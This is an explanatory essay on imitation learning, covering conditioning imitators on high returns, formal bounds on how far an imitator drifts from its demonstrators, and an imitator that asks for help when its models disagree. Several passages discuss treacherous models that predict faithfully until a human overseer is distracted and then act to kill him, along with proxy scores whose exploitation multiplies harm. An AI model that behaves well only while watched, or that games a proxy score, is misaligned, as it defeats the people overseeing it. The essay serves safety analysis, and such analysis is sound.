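# Conditioning Imitators to Outperform Their Demonstrators, and What It Does to Imitation's Safety Argument

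## What imitation learning promises, and what it means to condition an imitator

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from records of someone else acting. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) distinguishes it from reinforcement learning by the lack of reward feedback, which leaves the learner with no signal of whether a recorded action was good. A reinforcement learner tries actions, collects rewards and learns to favour the actions that earned more. Language models begin as imitators, learning to predict the next word of text that people wrote. Such a model generates text by drawing words one at a time from its predictions.

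Suppose a courier firm logs every trip its drivers make, recording what the cameras showed and what the driver did with the wheel, the pedals and the route. A model learns to predict what the driver will do next from the trip so far. The drivers are the demonstrators, and the model becomes an imitator once the firm samples from its predictions and uses the samples to drive a van. The drivers and the model are both policies, meaning rules that give a probability to each possible action in each situation. A trip is called an episode, or trajectory. If the firm attaches rewards to events during the trip, such as a point for each parcel that arrives on time, their sum is the trip's return. The firm wants prompt delivery by vans that hurt no one. Minutes per parcel is a proxy score for this, a measure that is easy to compute and stands in for the quality people want.

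### The quality ceiling

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) gives the usual statement of imitation's limit, that its performance is "typically upper-bounded by the performance of the demonstrator". When the demonstrators are several hundred drivers, this doesn't specify which of them sets the bound.

A perfect imitator matches the drivers' probabilities for the next action after every possible beginning of a trip. The probability of a whole trip is the product of the probabilities of each action and each response from the road, given everything that came before. The action probabilities are the same for the imitator and the drivers, and so are the road's. Each trip is therefore exactly as probable under the imitator as it was among the drivers, and anything computed from trips has the same average, including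 the return, the fuel bill and the crash rate. The imitator needs the whole history for this, because the early part of a trip is evidence about who is driving. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) makes the same allowance for data that come from a mixture of policies.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove the ceiling for single decisions. With k demonstrators, each equally likely to have supplied any given example, the best possible predictor is the plain average of their k behaviours. Average reward is linear in behaviour, so

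imitator's reward = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k) / k,

and an average cannot exceed its largest member. If three drivers average 60, 70 and 80 points, their imitator averages 70. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit anything, so more data or a bigger network will not lift the limit. Zhang and colleagues do leave one door open: if demonstrators turn up more often on the inputs they handle well, a weighted average might beat them all.

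The equation also applies to harm. If we set the reward to 1 when a bad event B occurs and 0 otherwise, where B is any outcome the designers want to be rare, the imitator's chance of B is the average of the demonstrators' chances. "As aligned as its demonstrators" therefore means as aligned as the demonstrators are on average, including the reckless drivers.

Claims to have outperformed the demonstrators vary in strength. The weakest is beating their average, which Brown and colleagues define as achieving an expected return above the mean return of the demonstrations. A system that copied only the better half of the trips would probably do this. Matching the best demonstrator is harder but requires no new behavior, since the system has to find the 80-point driver's habits in the data and copy only those.

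An imitator can beat every single demonstrator without any new behaviour. One driver may know the harbour and another the hill roads. A policy that copies each where each is good outdoes both, and every decision it makes has a precedent. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea. Its method estimates how skilled each demonstrator is in each situation, without skill labels, and learns a single policy that can outperform even the best of them. Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on games from the server Lichess, leaving out all players above a chosen rating. When the models drew moves straight from their predictions, none surpassed the strongest players in their data, as the ceiling requires. At a very low temperature, a sampling setting that makes a model play its most probable move almost every time, the models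 that had seen players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The model with a cap of 1500 did not get past its own players. Blunders differ from player to player while good moves recur, so playing the most common move works like a majority vote. Low temperature differs from conditioning because it uses no information about the outcome, but the result shows that the ceiling applies to sampling from an imitator's unaltered predictions, and that any change to the sampling can break it.

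The strongest claim is that a system can behave unlike anything in the data. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and Bossens (2025) consider exploring the environment and collecting new data essential for going beyond the expert, and their algorithm rewards visits to states that deviate from the demonstrations. The chess models surpassed their demonstrators without exploring, but in a weaker sense. Zhang and colleagues claim only the removal of errors and expressly disclaim evidence of solutions that a human expert could not have devised.

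### The safety argument and its premises

An imitator stays close to its data, which limits its quality but is also the reason to think it safe. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes this argument about human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any human and easy to tell from one, whereas an advanced imitator will probably imitate well. The same reasoning applies to vans and red lights. It rests on four premises, which should be named separately because each needs its own evidence.

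The *record premise* is that the demonstrators rarely do terrible things. For driving, the firm can check its accident reports. The check is weaker for seizing power, because nobody has had the abilities that an advanced AI might have, and some of humanity's good record may come from lack of opportunity. Cohen and Hutter give a partial answer in their reply to another worry, that a model might play the villain of a story about a superintelligence. They point out that a story by a human author will not contain a plan that takes over the real world, because humans cannot produce such plans. That answer depends on the quality ceiling, so lifting the ceiling weakens it.

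The *support premise* is that the imitator does nothing the demonstrators would never do. A distribution's support is the set of behaviours to which it gives more than zero probability, and a perfect imitator has the same support as its demonstrators. A trained network only approximates this. In a 2019 post titled *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger objects that a flexible model will learn roughly the planning process behind human decisions and get some part of it wrong. For example, a person might plan over a limited period and the model might infer the same planning without the limit, which could leave it with dangerous goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all of its training data, and that even very thorough human effort is easy to distinguish from limitless effort, so training would correct the error. Their reply is convincing where the records show people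 limiting their effort, but less so in situations the records hardly cover.

The *frequency premise* is that the imitator does rare things about as rarely as the demonstrators do. This is stricter than the support premise. A driver who runs one red light in a thousand has put red-light running into the support, so safety then depends on the imitator running them no more often than that. The frequency premise is also hard to ensure, because a single mistake during learning can lead to completely different events, as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) observe in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator starts out ignorant and can ask the demonstrator for help. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its likelihood under the imitator has an upper bound.

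The last premise, the *no-score premise*, is that nothing in training rewards exploiting a flawed score. An imitator of couriers gains nothing in training by running red lights more often than the couriers did, because training rewards only accurate prediction. A reinforcement learner rewarded for each minute saved does gain. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a reward that differs from the designers' true aims even on rare occasions can lead to very bad outcomes, in theory and in practice. They also describe all the leading language models of the time as reinforcement learners trained with a penalty for straying from a purely predictive base model. The premise therefore holds for the base model but not for the finished product.

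### Conditioning as one operation

Matching the average driver is a modest goal when the logs contain so many better trips. The firm can try to produce trips like those by conditioning, which means sampling from the imitator's distribution given a target event G, such as "this trip ends among the fastest 1%".

G can enter in three ways. First, the model may receive a desired return as an input, which makes it a return-conditioned policy. During training, the input is the return that each recorded episode went on to earn, and at run time the user enters a high number. Second, a rater or classifier may attach a quality label to each piece of training data, so that the user can later ask for a "good" continuation. Third, the user may write a prompt, such as an instruction to answer as a specialist. Prompts have the loosest link to quality, because nobody sorted the training text by merit, and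 the words help only to the extent that similar openings came before better text.

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed giving a network reward as an input, whereas standard methods predict it. The network receives commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time" and learns which actions went with them. Any stretch of past experience can serve as an example, because the reward it brought is known afterwards, and a single trial of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million examples. Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a language model on text with a control code in front, so that it learned the distribution of text given the code. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) describes CTRL as a model of 1.6 billion parameters with around 50 codes. The code for reviews can be followed by a high or low rating, which makes it an early quality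 label. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, then gave reward as an input to a transformer, the architecture of today's language models, by writing each episode as a sequence of situations, actions and returns-to-go (the part of the return still to come). They liken the desired return to a prompt that selects a level of skill.

Underneath, all of this is Bayes' rule. For an action a in a given situation,

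P(a given G) = P(a) × P(G given a) / P(G).

Here P(a) is the probability that the plain imitator takes the action, P(G given a) is how often G follows when a demonstrator takes that action and then carries on as usual, and P(G) is how often G happens overall. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives the rule for return-conditioned policies and describes it as a re-weighting of the original behaviour. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula for continuous returns, using probability densities. The rule also covers a quantilizer, which samples at random from the top fraction of a base distribution ranked by a proxy score. In that case, G means that the action is in the top fraction. The common practice of training only on successful episodes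 fits the rule too. Russo treats filtering and return-conditioning as a single procedure, "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeeded".

Some made-up figures for the couriers illustrate the rule. G is a trip among the fastest 1%, and for simplicity, each trip involves one decision.

| What the driver does | P(a) | P(G given a) | P(a) × P(G given a) | P(a given G) | Change |
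|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the usual route | 90% | 0.2% | 0.18% | 18% | × 0.2 |
| Takes a back-street short cut | 9.5% | 6% | 0.57% | 57% | × 6 |
| Runs red lights | 0.5% | 50% | 0.25% | 25% | × 50 |
| All trips | 100% | | 1.00% = P(G) | 100% | |

The plain imitator finishes among the fastest 1% on one trip in a hundred, and the conditioned imitator does so on about 16 in a hundred (18% × 0.2% + 57% × 6% + 25% × 50%). The conditioned imitator misses on the other 84 because some of the recorded trips were fast thanks to a run of green lights. As Russo points out more generally, an imitator can copy what the drivers did on those trips but can't re-create their luck. Much of the gain is the kind the firm hoped for, since most trips now use the short cut, which only a minority did before. But red-light running has also risen, from one trip in 200 to one in four.

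The gain from conditioning depends on how much the P(G given a) column varies between actions. Russo's own example is at the opposite extreme, with two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and that the demonstrator picks equally often. Conditioning on success makes the imitator pick them 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, which raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, one hundredth of the possible gain. Russo proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate, but success here means whatever the designers defined it to be, which for the couriers was speed.

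In the table, G happened one time in a hundred, and conditioning on it made the worst behaviour fifty times as common. Anyone who wants results much better than usual will be tempted to ask for something rarer, perhaps the best trip in ten thousand, or a trip faster than any in the logs. The safety argument was about how the drivers usually drive, so we need to check which of its four premises still hold for the imitator when G is rare.

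## Formal bounds on how far an imitator strays from its demonstrator

A trained model meets the frequency premise only approximately. Before we can estimate the effect of conditioning on a rare G, we need to know how far the plain imitator drifts from the drivers when it makes small errors. Most of the theory bounds the average reward the imitator loses. A smaller part bounds how much more often the imitator causes a bad event B than the drivers do, which is what the safety argument needs.

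### Errors that compound

Suppose the firm tests the courier model on recorded trips that it kept out of training, and the model picks a different action from the driver at one step in 10,000. A trip has 1,000 steps, so this looks like one error in ten trips. But every situation in the test came about through a driver's choices. When the model drives, its first error may leave the van halfway onto the pavement, where no driver ever put one, and the records are no guide there. In the worst case it errs at every remaining step. Let ε be the error rate in the test and T the number of steps. A first error comes at any given step with a chance of about ε and spoils all the later ones, so the expected number of bad steps is roughly

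ε(T − 1) + ε(T − 2) + … + ε ≈ T²ε / 2.

For the couriers that is 50 bad steps per trip, compared with the 0.1 expected from the test. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the total cannot exceed T²ε, according to Cohen and colleagues' review of earlier work. Such a pessimistic bound is justified in general, because a loss of this order can occur in an environment with only three states, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*

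Practitioners are familiar with the gap between how an imitator performs in tests and how it performs in use. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) call this gap dramatic for models that receive previous actions as input. Such a model can do well on recorded driving by repeating the driver's last action, since a driver who is braking usually keeps braking. When the model itself drives, it repeats its own last action. This is a problem because an imitator of many drivers needs the history of previous actions.

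The usual remedy is to let the model drive during training while a demonstrator supplies the right answers. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method, DAgger, comes from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), which reports tests on a 3D racing game and on Super Mario Bros. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) gives the loop in formulas. In round t, the demonstrator π* and the current model π̂ share control,

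πₜ = βₜ π* + (1 − βₜ) π̂ₜ,

where βₜ is the demonstrator's share. The demonstrator labels each situation that comes up with the action they would have taken. These examples join the ones from all earlier rounds, and the model trains again on the whole pile. It now has examples of vans halfway onto the pavement, each with the right way back.

The loss after interactive training is of order μTε, where μ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a wrong turn adds about one point, the total is about Tε, or 0.1 for the couriers. If one action can ruin the whole trip, μ is as large as T and the bound is T²ε again. Interactive training therefore helps most when someone can correct the mistake, which is often impossible for the events B that worry designers.

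### Whether longer tasks are harder to imitate

Behaviour cloning, which trains a policy directly on recorded demonstrations, seemed to need far more data as tasks grew longer. Foster and colleagues show that much of this extra need came from how earlier proofs measured error. Those proofs started from the average error per step, which is about log N / n for n demonstrations and N candidate policies, regardless of how long the demonstrations are. They then multiplied it by T, the number of steps at which the policy could go wrong, and by R, the range of the total reward.

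Foster and colleagues count trips where the earlier proofs counted steps. Take a deterministic driver, who always does the same thing in the same situation, and ask how likely the model is to depart from that driver anywhere on a trip. Up to the first departure, the driver's trip and the model's trip are identical. The probability is therefore the same whoever is at the wheel, and records of the driver alone carry the information needed to estimate it. Training with the logarithmic loss, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the recorded actions and is the standard way to train language models, pushes this whole-trip probability down in proportion to log N / n, with no factor for length. With probability at least 1 − δ,

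reward lost ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) / n.

For a million candidates and 95% confidence, about 14,000 recorded trips guarantee a loss of at most 1% of R, whether a trip has 100 steps or 10,000. But a network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, and if each counts as a candidate, the same guarantee requires about nine billion trips.

The result also requires a model that uses the same weights at every step, as transformers do, and a driver who always acts the same way in the same situation. For demonstrators who vary, the loss can be as large as T√(log N / n), up to constants, when every step carries reward. Keeping the loss below a fixed number of points then requires the number of records to grow with the square of the trip's length, and Foster and colleagues prove that in the worst case no interactive method can do better. A pool of several hundred couriers varies, and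 so does anyone who writes text. In their experiments, with rewards scaled so that the horizon didn't inflate them, the gap to the expert did not widen with longer episodes in a simulated walking robot or in the Atari game BeamRider. Small language-generation tests gave mostly similar results, which they describe as more nuanced.

The same bound applies to a bad event B if a trip scores one point when B does not happen and zero when it does, so that R = 1. Then 14,000 recorded trips guarantee that the imitator's chance of B exceeds the driver's by at most one percentage point. That margin is acceptable if B is a late parcel. If B is a death and the driver causes one in a million trips, one percentage point is 10,000 times the driver's own rate, and reducing the margin to one in a million takes about 140 million recorded trips. Cohen and colleagues object to all earlier bounds for this reason.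 They argue that a rise from 1% to 2% should worry us much less than a rise from one in a billion to 1%, but a bound on average loss treats the two rises as nearly the same.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen and colleagues also object that earlier theory lets the learner start again. In their examples, a driving agent can learn from crashes only if it gets a new car after each one, and a sales representative who emails potential clients can't restart a relationship. Their imitator learns while it acts, in an environment that never resets, with the demonstrator on call.

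The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. The list may be infinite, for instance all programs that compute a policy, with less weight for longer programs. Whenever the demonstrator chooses an action, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave the action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1, which gives the posterior weights. The imitator's own actions don't count as evidence, so it can't confirm its own guesses.

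At each step, the imitator ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it, where α is a small number the designers choose. For each action, it then takes the lowest probability that any kept model gives. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to pick the action. Here is a made-up case for a courier at a junction, with α = 0.05.

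| Model of the driver | Weight | Left | Straight on | Right | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 30% | 0% | yes |
| B | 30% | 60% | 40% | 0% | yes |
| C | 9% | 50% | 30% | 20% | yes |
| D | 1% | 10% | 10% | 80% | no (0.01 < 0.05) |
| Imitator acts alone | | 50% | 30% | 0% | asks with 20% |

An ordinary weighted average of the four models would turn right 2.6% of the time. The cautious imitator never turns right on its own, because two credible models give a right turn zero probability. If the designers lower α to 0.005, model D joins the set, the minimums fall to 10%, 10% and 0%, and the imitator asks 80% of the time.

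The guarantees depend on an assumption called realizability: the true demonstrator is one of the models on the list. Let w be its prior weight, |A| the number of possible actions and θₜ the probability of asking at step t. Theorem 1 limits the questions:

expected value of (θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …) ≤ s, where s = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The sum of the cubes can be finite only if θₜ shrinks toward zero, so the imitator asks less and less often, though it may never stop asking. For example, if θₜ fell like 1/√t, the sum of its cubes would be finite while the number of questions grew without limit.

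Theorem 2 concerns the set of kept models. Call E the event that the true model stays in the set at every step, for ever. Then

P(E) ≥ 1 − α/w,

so α should be well below w. While E holds, the true driver is one of the models over which the imitator takes the minimum, so its own probability for an action never exceeds the driver's. When it asks, it gets the driver's probabilities. Its total probability for any action is therefore at most (1 + θₜ) times the driver's. In particular, it never does what the driver would never do, which is the support premise, and here it has a proof.

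Over a whole history, the factors (1 + θₜ) multiply, which loosens the frequency premise. Theorem 5 bounds the damage. If the demonstrator acting throughout would bring about B within T steps with probability p, then

P(B and E, with the imitator acting) ≤ T²s / L³,

where L = log(T²s / 27p) − 3 log log(1 + (T²s/p)^(1/3) / 3).

As p shrinks towards zero, L grows and the bound shrinks, but only with the cube of a logarithm. Squaring p, say from one in a million to one in a trillion, divides the bound by at most about eight. The theorem also requires what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which means the world must respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. Other road users would break this condition if they cut in front of vans because the vans were driverless.

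### Putting numbers into the guarantee

Cohen and colleagues test the algorithm on an invented travel agency. Three clients ask for restaurant recommendations, and the agent answers four yes-or-no questions about each restaurant, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. The agent says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the question. This gives twelve probabilities and 3¹² = 531,441 possible models. A client leaves when the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of four probabilities as under the correct set for that client.

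With α = 10⁻¹⁴ and 20 random seeds, the imitator asked 487 ± 53 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client left. About 12,300 of the steps bring a request, so it handled some 96% of requests alone. At step 1,000 of one run, the kept models assigned probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 to one recommendation for the second client, and the imitator cautiously used the lowest, 0.11. But 20 runs are too few to rule out occasional losses. An imitator that lost a client in one run out of ten would still lose none in 20 runs about 12% of the time. The true agent was also on the list by construction, so the experiment could not test realizability.

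In the same example, equal prior weight on all the models gives w = 1/531,441. Theorem 2 then gives a strong guarantee, that the true model stays in the set with probability at least 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁹. Theorem 5 is much weaker here. There are 17 possible actions (16 recommendations and doing nothing), so s ≈ 2 × 10⁵⁰ and T²s ≈ 2 × 10⁵⁹. The proof implies that the bound on B drops below 1 only when p is below e^(−(T²s)^(1/3)), or about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹).

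No possible event in the travel agency is that rare. Any given client request has a probability of at least 1/16, and any recommendation the agent might make has at least 1/81, so every possible history over 32,768 steps has a probability above e^(−235,000). Theorem 5 is therefore informative only about events that the agent would never cause, which the rule of taking the minimum already excludes. Raising α doesn't fix this. Even with two actions, half the prior weight on the truth, α = 0.01 and a single step, p must be below e^(−493) for the theorem to be informative. The theorem establishes that unlikely events stay unlikely in the limit, but it gives no usable number here.

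The bound is loose partly because the proof treats a step on which the imitator is certain to ask as one that could double the odds of B, although a decision by the demonstrator can't change those odds. If the probabilities of asking add up to 487 over a run, as they roughly did in the experiment, the factors multiply to at least 2⁴⁸⁷. Cohen and colleagues say they don't know whether the dependence on α³ can be improved. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that announced the paper, Cohen invites help making the bounds much tighter. For now, the guarantee that applies in practice is the step-by-step inequality, together with Theorem 2.

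### Objections to the guarantee

Cohen and colleagues concede that realizability is often infeasible, since any computational model will differ from the person it describes. They hope, but do not prove, that if the closest model on the list rarely causes a bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it too. Krueger's worry in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, that an imitator could learn human planning without its limits, also starts from this mismatch between model and person. The cautious imitator can avoid this problem if the right planning process is on its list, because planners with and without a limited horizon will at some point recommend different actions, and the disagreement triggers a question. If every model on the list lacks the limit, the imitator won't ask. Krueger says he is very uncertain and lists reasons the problem might be mild, including that the approximation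 may be good enough and that designers could restrict the model family to exclude planners.

The forum post's title refers to a related fear, that a learning process may select a model with goals of its own, which predicts correctly until a wrong prediction serves those goals. Commenters call such models treacherous. One of them tested the choice of α with an example in which there are 10 billion equally weighted models and only one is right. All the others take into account that the human keeps a hammer for smashing a machine that misbehaves, so they predict perfectly until he is distracted, and then all choose the action that kills him. With α = 10⁻⁴, the set has room for 10,000 models. All the models predict equally well before the attack, so the right one has a one-in-a-million chance of being in the set. If it is left out, the models in the set agree, and the imitator kills the human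 without asking. With α below 10⁻¹⁰, every model is in the set, the right one disagrees with the others, and the imitator asks.

Cohen replied that a small enough α makes it as likely as one wishes that the right model never leaves the set, and Theorem 2 supports him. But a safe α depends on w, which the designers don't know, and the paper offers no general guidance on estimating it. Choosing a smaller α to be safe also raises the bound on questions, which grows with 1/α³. The commenter also noted that once the demonstrator has been killed, the imitator's questions get no action in reply. The weight then moves to models that predict inaction, and the imitator converges on its demonstrator as promised.

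How many questions the imitator would have to ask if its list included treacherous models is still in dispute. Another commenter imagined N models and N decisions, with a different wrong model disagreeing with the rest at nearly every decision. Any model that disagrees might be the right one, so the imitator has to ask about all N decisions, and the number of questions grows like 1/w. He put w at less than 2^(−10¹⁴) for a model of a human. Cohen answered that most wrong models actually fail together on the first observations, so the number of early questions is logarithmic in 1/w. The remaining number is the combined weight of the treacherous models divided by the weight of the right one. The commenter replied that if models run to a trillion bits, a treacherous one could easily be 100 bits shorter than the right one, which makes the ratio about 10³⁰. Cohen expected treacherous models to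 be longer, since they have to compute both the truth and when to depart from it.

Cohen and Hutter defend a version of this reply in their later paper. They consider the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere broadcast the training data so that they can insert a well-timed lie. Such beings would have to pick our world from some range of important and exploitable worlds. A model that draws from the same range directly, without the beings, explains the data as well and is simpler, so a predictor should prefer it. This is a good argument against that hypothesis, but it doesn't settle the general ratio, which neither side has measured and which depends on the relative lengths of descriptions that nobody can write down.

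It is also uncertain whether this algorithm carries over to neural networks, since a training run produces one network, with no ranked list of alternatives. Some of the experiments that Cohen and colleagues review approximate the idea by training an ensemble of imitators and handing control to the demonstrator when the imitators disagree enough. The learner was more robust, but all of these experiments used environments that restart. A commenter on the post objected that networks with the same architecture and data may share errors, in which case they would agree when they should hand over control. Cohen accepted this and claimed a solution only in theory, for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

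### Small average divergence and rare disasters

Many results about imitators, including Theorem 4 of Cohen and colleagues, use KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Here it is the average, over histories the imitator produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of the imitator's probability to the demonstrator's. Theorem 4 bounds this divergence over T steps by a quantity that grows like T^(2/3), so the divergence per step goes to zero.

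A small average divergence per step still allows a large change in the probability of a rare event. Suppose the total divergence over a 1,000-step trip is 1, or 0.001 per step. If all of it comes from a single event B that the drivers cause once in a million trips, the imitator could cause B on more than 9% of trips. Guaranteeing that B becomes at most twice as likely would require a total divergence below about 4 × 10⁻⁷. Cohen said in the forum discussion that his bound on the divergence doesn't approach zero however much data the imitator has.

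Ordinary training constrains the imitator even less, because the logarithmic loss is averaged over what the demonstrators did. An imitator that does something no driver has ever done on 1% of its trips, and is otherwise perfect, has a loss only about 0.01 per trip higher than a perfect imitator's. The divergence would be infinite if the average were taken over the imitator's histories, as in Theorem 4. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence for the support premise, and conditioning can make these unprecedented actions more common if they lead to G.

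### Keeping someone to ask

If a low average error can't rule out disasters, the learner needs another source of information about them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm and observes that nearly all of learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful. Most online learning algorithms in effect try every behaviour and see what works, which is safe only if catastrophe is impossible. The paper therefore looks for conditions under which a learner can provably avoid catastrophe, and it recommends that high-stakes systems have a designated supervisor to consult. This aim is narrower than matching the demonstrator in everything. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), from which Cohen and colleagues took the idea of being conservative about probabilities, aims to go beyond matching. It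 gives a reward-seeking agent a mentor, in the hope that the agent will outdo some mentors.

The supervisor has to be available for as long as the system runs. In the travel agency, the imitator asked about 4% of requests, and a client can wait for an answer, but a van on a fast road can wait only if it can stop safely. One forum commenter suggested that many systems built this way might all stop and defer at the same moment. The demonstrator's answers are also only as good as its understanding of the case. A courier can tell the imitator what to do at an unfamiliar junction, but is much less help with a plan that no courier would have thought of, and such plans become more likely when the firm asks for a trip faster than any in the logs.

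## How asking for a high return can beat the average demonstrator, and when it cannot

Before weighing the danger of asking for an exceptional trip, the firm should know how much this could improve its deliveries. Most of the theory on this question concerns return-conditioned policies. The best-known of these, the Decision Transformer of Chen and colleagues, is an imitator with one extra input, so it is fairly easy to see where any gain over the average driver comes from.

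### A Decision Transformer step by step

The training data are recorded episodes with three items for each step: the return-to-go, the situation and the action. If a courier's three-step trip earns 2, 0 and 1 points, its returns-to-go are 3, 1 and 1, and the record becomes

3, s₁, a₁, 1, s₂, a₂, 1, s₃, a₃.

The model takes in the last K steps, usually 30 in the Atari experiments, and learns to predict each action from the items before it. When the actions come from a fixed list, the loss is the logarithmic loss used to train language models. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions, so the best prediction is an average. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the model may steer straight at it, which breaks the support premise even when no one has asked for a high return.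 Both losses count bad trips as much as good ones, so training gives the model no preference for high returns.

At run time, an operator specifies the preference for a high return by entering a target return, perhaps that of an expert, along with the first situation. The model outputs an action, and the environment produces a reward and a new situation. The software subtracts the reward from the target, so that a target of 90 becomes 85 after a reward of 5, and the loop repeats until the episode ends. The input also includes the returns-to-go from the last K steps. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) argues that conditioning on this full history of returns-to-go is unnecessary in theory and harms performance in practice.

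Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a walker on a network of nodes, one of which is the goal. The walker loses a point for each step until it reaches the goal. A model trained only on random walks produced shortest paths, because some random walks happen to go straight to the goal and their returns mark them. For this example, the researchers changed the loop so that at each node the model first generated the highest return it could and then conditioned on it.

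### Where the gain comes from

With unlimited data, the model's policy is the re-weighting by Bayes' rule from the red-light example, with "the return-to-go is g" as the target event:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

Here β is the demonstrators' policy and s is the present situation.

Suppose drivers pass two junctions, and at each they choose between the main road, worth 1 point, and a lane, worth 2. They take the lane 30% of the time at the first junction and 20% at the second, regardless of their first choice, so they average 2.5 points. If the operator asks the imitator for 4 points, its probability of taking the lane at the first junction is 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.06 = 1. That earns 2 points and leaves a target of 2, which only the lane meets at the second junction. The imitator therefore earns 4 points on every trip, while the drivers did so on 6% of theirs. If the operator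 asks for 3, the imitator takes the lane first on 63% of trips and the main road first on the rest, then takes the other road at the second junction, and earns exactly 3.

This works for any number of steps as long as each action has a fixed result. The chance of earning the target after the first action then equals the chance of earning the remaining target from the next situation, which is the denominator of the next step. The fractions cancel along the trip, and

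P(trip, conditioned on g) = P(trip, demonstrators) / P(g) if the trip earns g, and 0 otherwise.

The conditioned imitator reproduces the recorded trips that earned g, in their original proportions. A firm could get much the same by cloning only its best trips. Chen and colleagues compared their model with such clones and found it competitive with the best one on most tasks, although choosing the best fraction to clone required test runs. A return-conditioned policy has the advantage of covering many targets with one training run. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal as a family of policies, one for each target return.

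### Luck

The fractions no longer cancel if the result of an action depends on chance. Suppose a safe action always returns 1, and a gamble returns 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.5. Drivers who choose each half the time average 0.75. Every record with a return of 10 is a gamble, so a policy conditioned on 10 always gambles and averages 0.5, worse than the drivers. It would always gamble even if only one driver in a thousand had ever gambled. More data wouldn't help, because the formula already assumes unlimited data.

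Russo's proof that conditioning on success never lowers the success rate still holds here. The chance of getting 10 has doubled, from 2.5% to 5%. Conditioning raises the probability of the outcome the operator asks for, but when luck affects returns, it can also lower the average return.

Asking for a return of 1 would solve this case, but a lucky gamble can also earn a modest return. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example with three equally common actions. One always returns 1, and the other two are gambles, one of which returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The safe action accounts for two thirds of the episodes that returned 1, and this gamble accounts for the other third. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 copies that mix and averages −0.17.

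Sometimes no target return gives the best policy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues, in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, construct such a case in which the only possible returns are 0 and 1. For example, suppose drivers take a good route on 5% of trips and arrive on time on 95% of those. On the other 95% of trips they take a bad route and arrive on time on only 5% of those. Half of the on-time trips then used the bad route, so an imitator conditioned on being on time also takes the bad route half the time. It arrives on time on 50% of trips, compared with 9.5% for the drivers and 95% for always taking the good route.

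Paster and colleagues prove an exact condition that separates these cases from the junctions. With unlimited data, a conditioned policy always reaches its target if and only if conditioning on the target does not change the probability of each next situation, given the actions so far. The gamble fails this test because it pays off only 5% of the time, but every time it appears in records with a return of 10.

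ESPER fixes this by replacing the return with a label that carries no information about luck. One network sorts episodes into clusters, and another tries to predict the next situation using the cluster label. Training penalizes the sorting network for labels that help this prediction and rewards it for labels that help predict the actions. Each episode is then assigned the average return of its cluster, and an ordinary return-conditioned policy learns from the relabelled data. In the gamble, the clusters would be "safe" with a return of 1 and "gamble" with a return of 0.5, so requesting the highest available return leads to the safe action. On the ESPER paper's own gambling task, ESPER reached the maximum of 1.0, while plain return conditioning averaged about zero. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) also separates what the policy controls from the randomness of the environment, and it includes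 a proof that the resulting policies achieve the returns they are conditioned on.

ESPER's clusters behave like records from several different policies, so asking for the highest average return effectively selects the best of those policies. In the courier example, the model would imitate the 80-point driver and ignore a 70-point driver who once had a run of green lights.

### Coverage

An operator who asks for a return needs records of episodes that earned it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues state how many in a theorem about episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step:

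target − average return achieved ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

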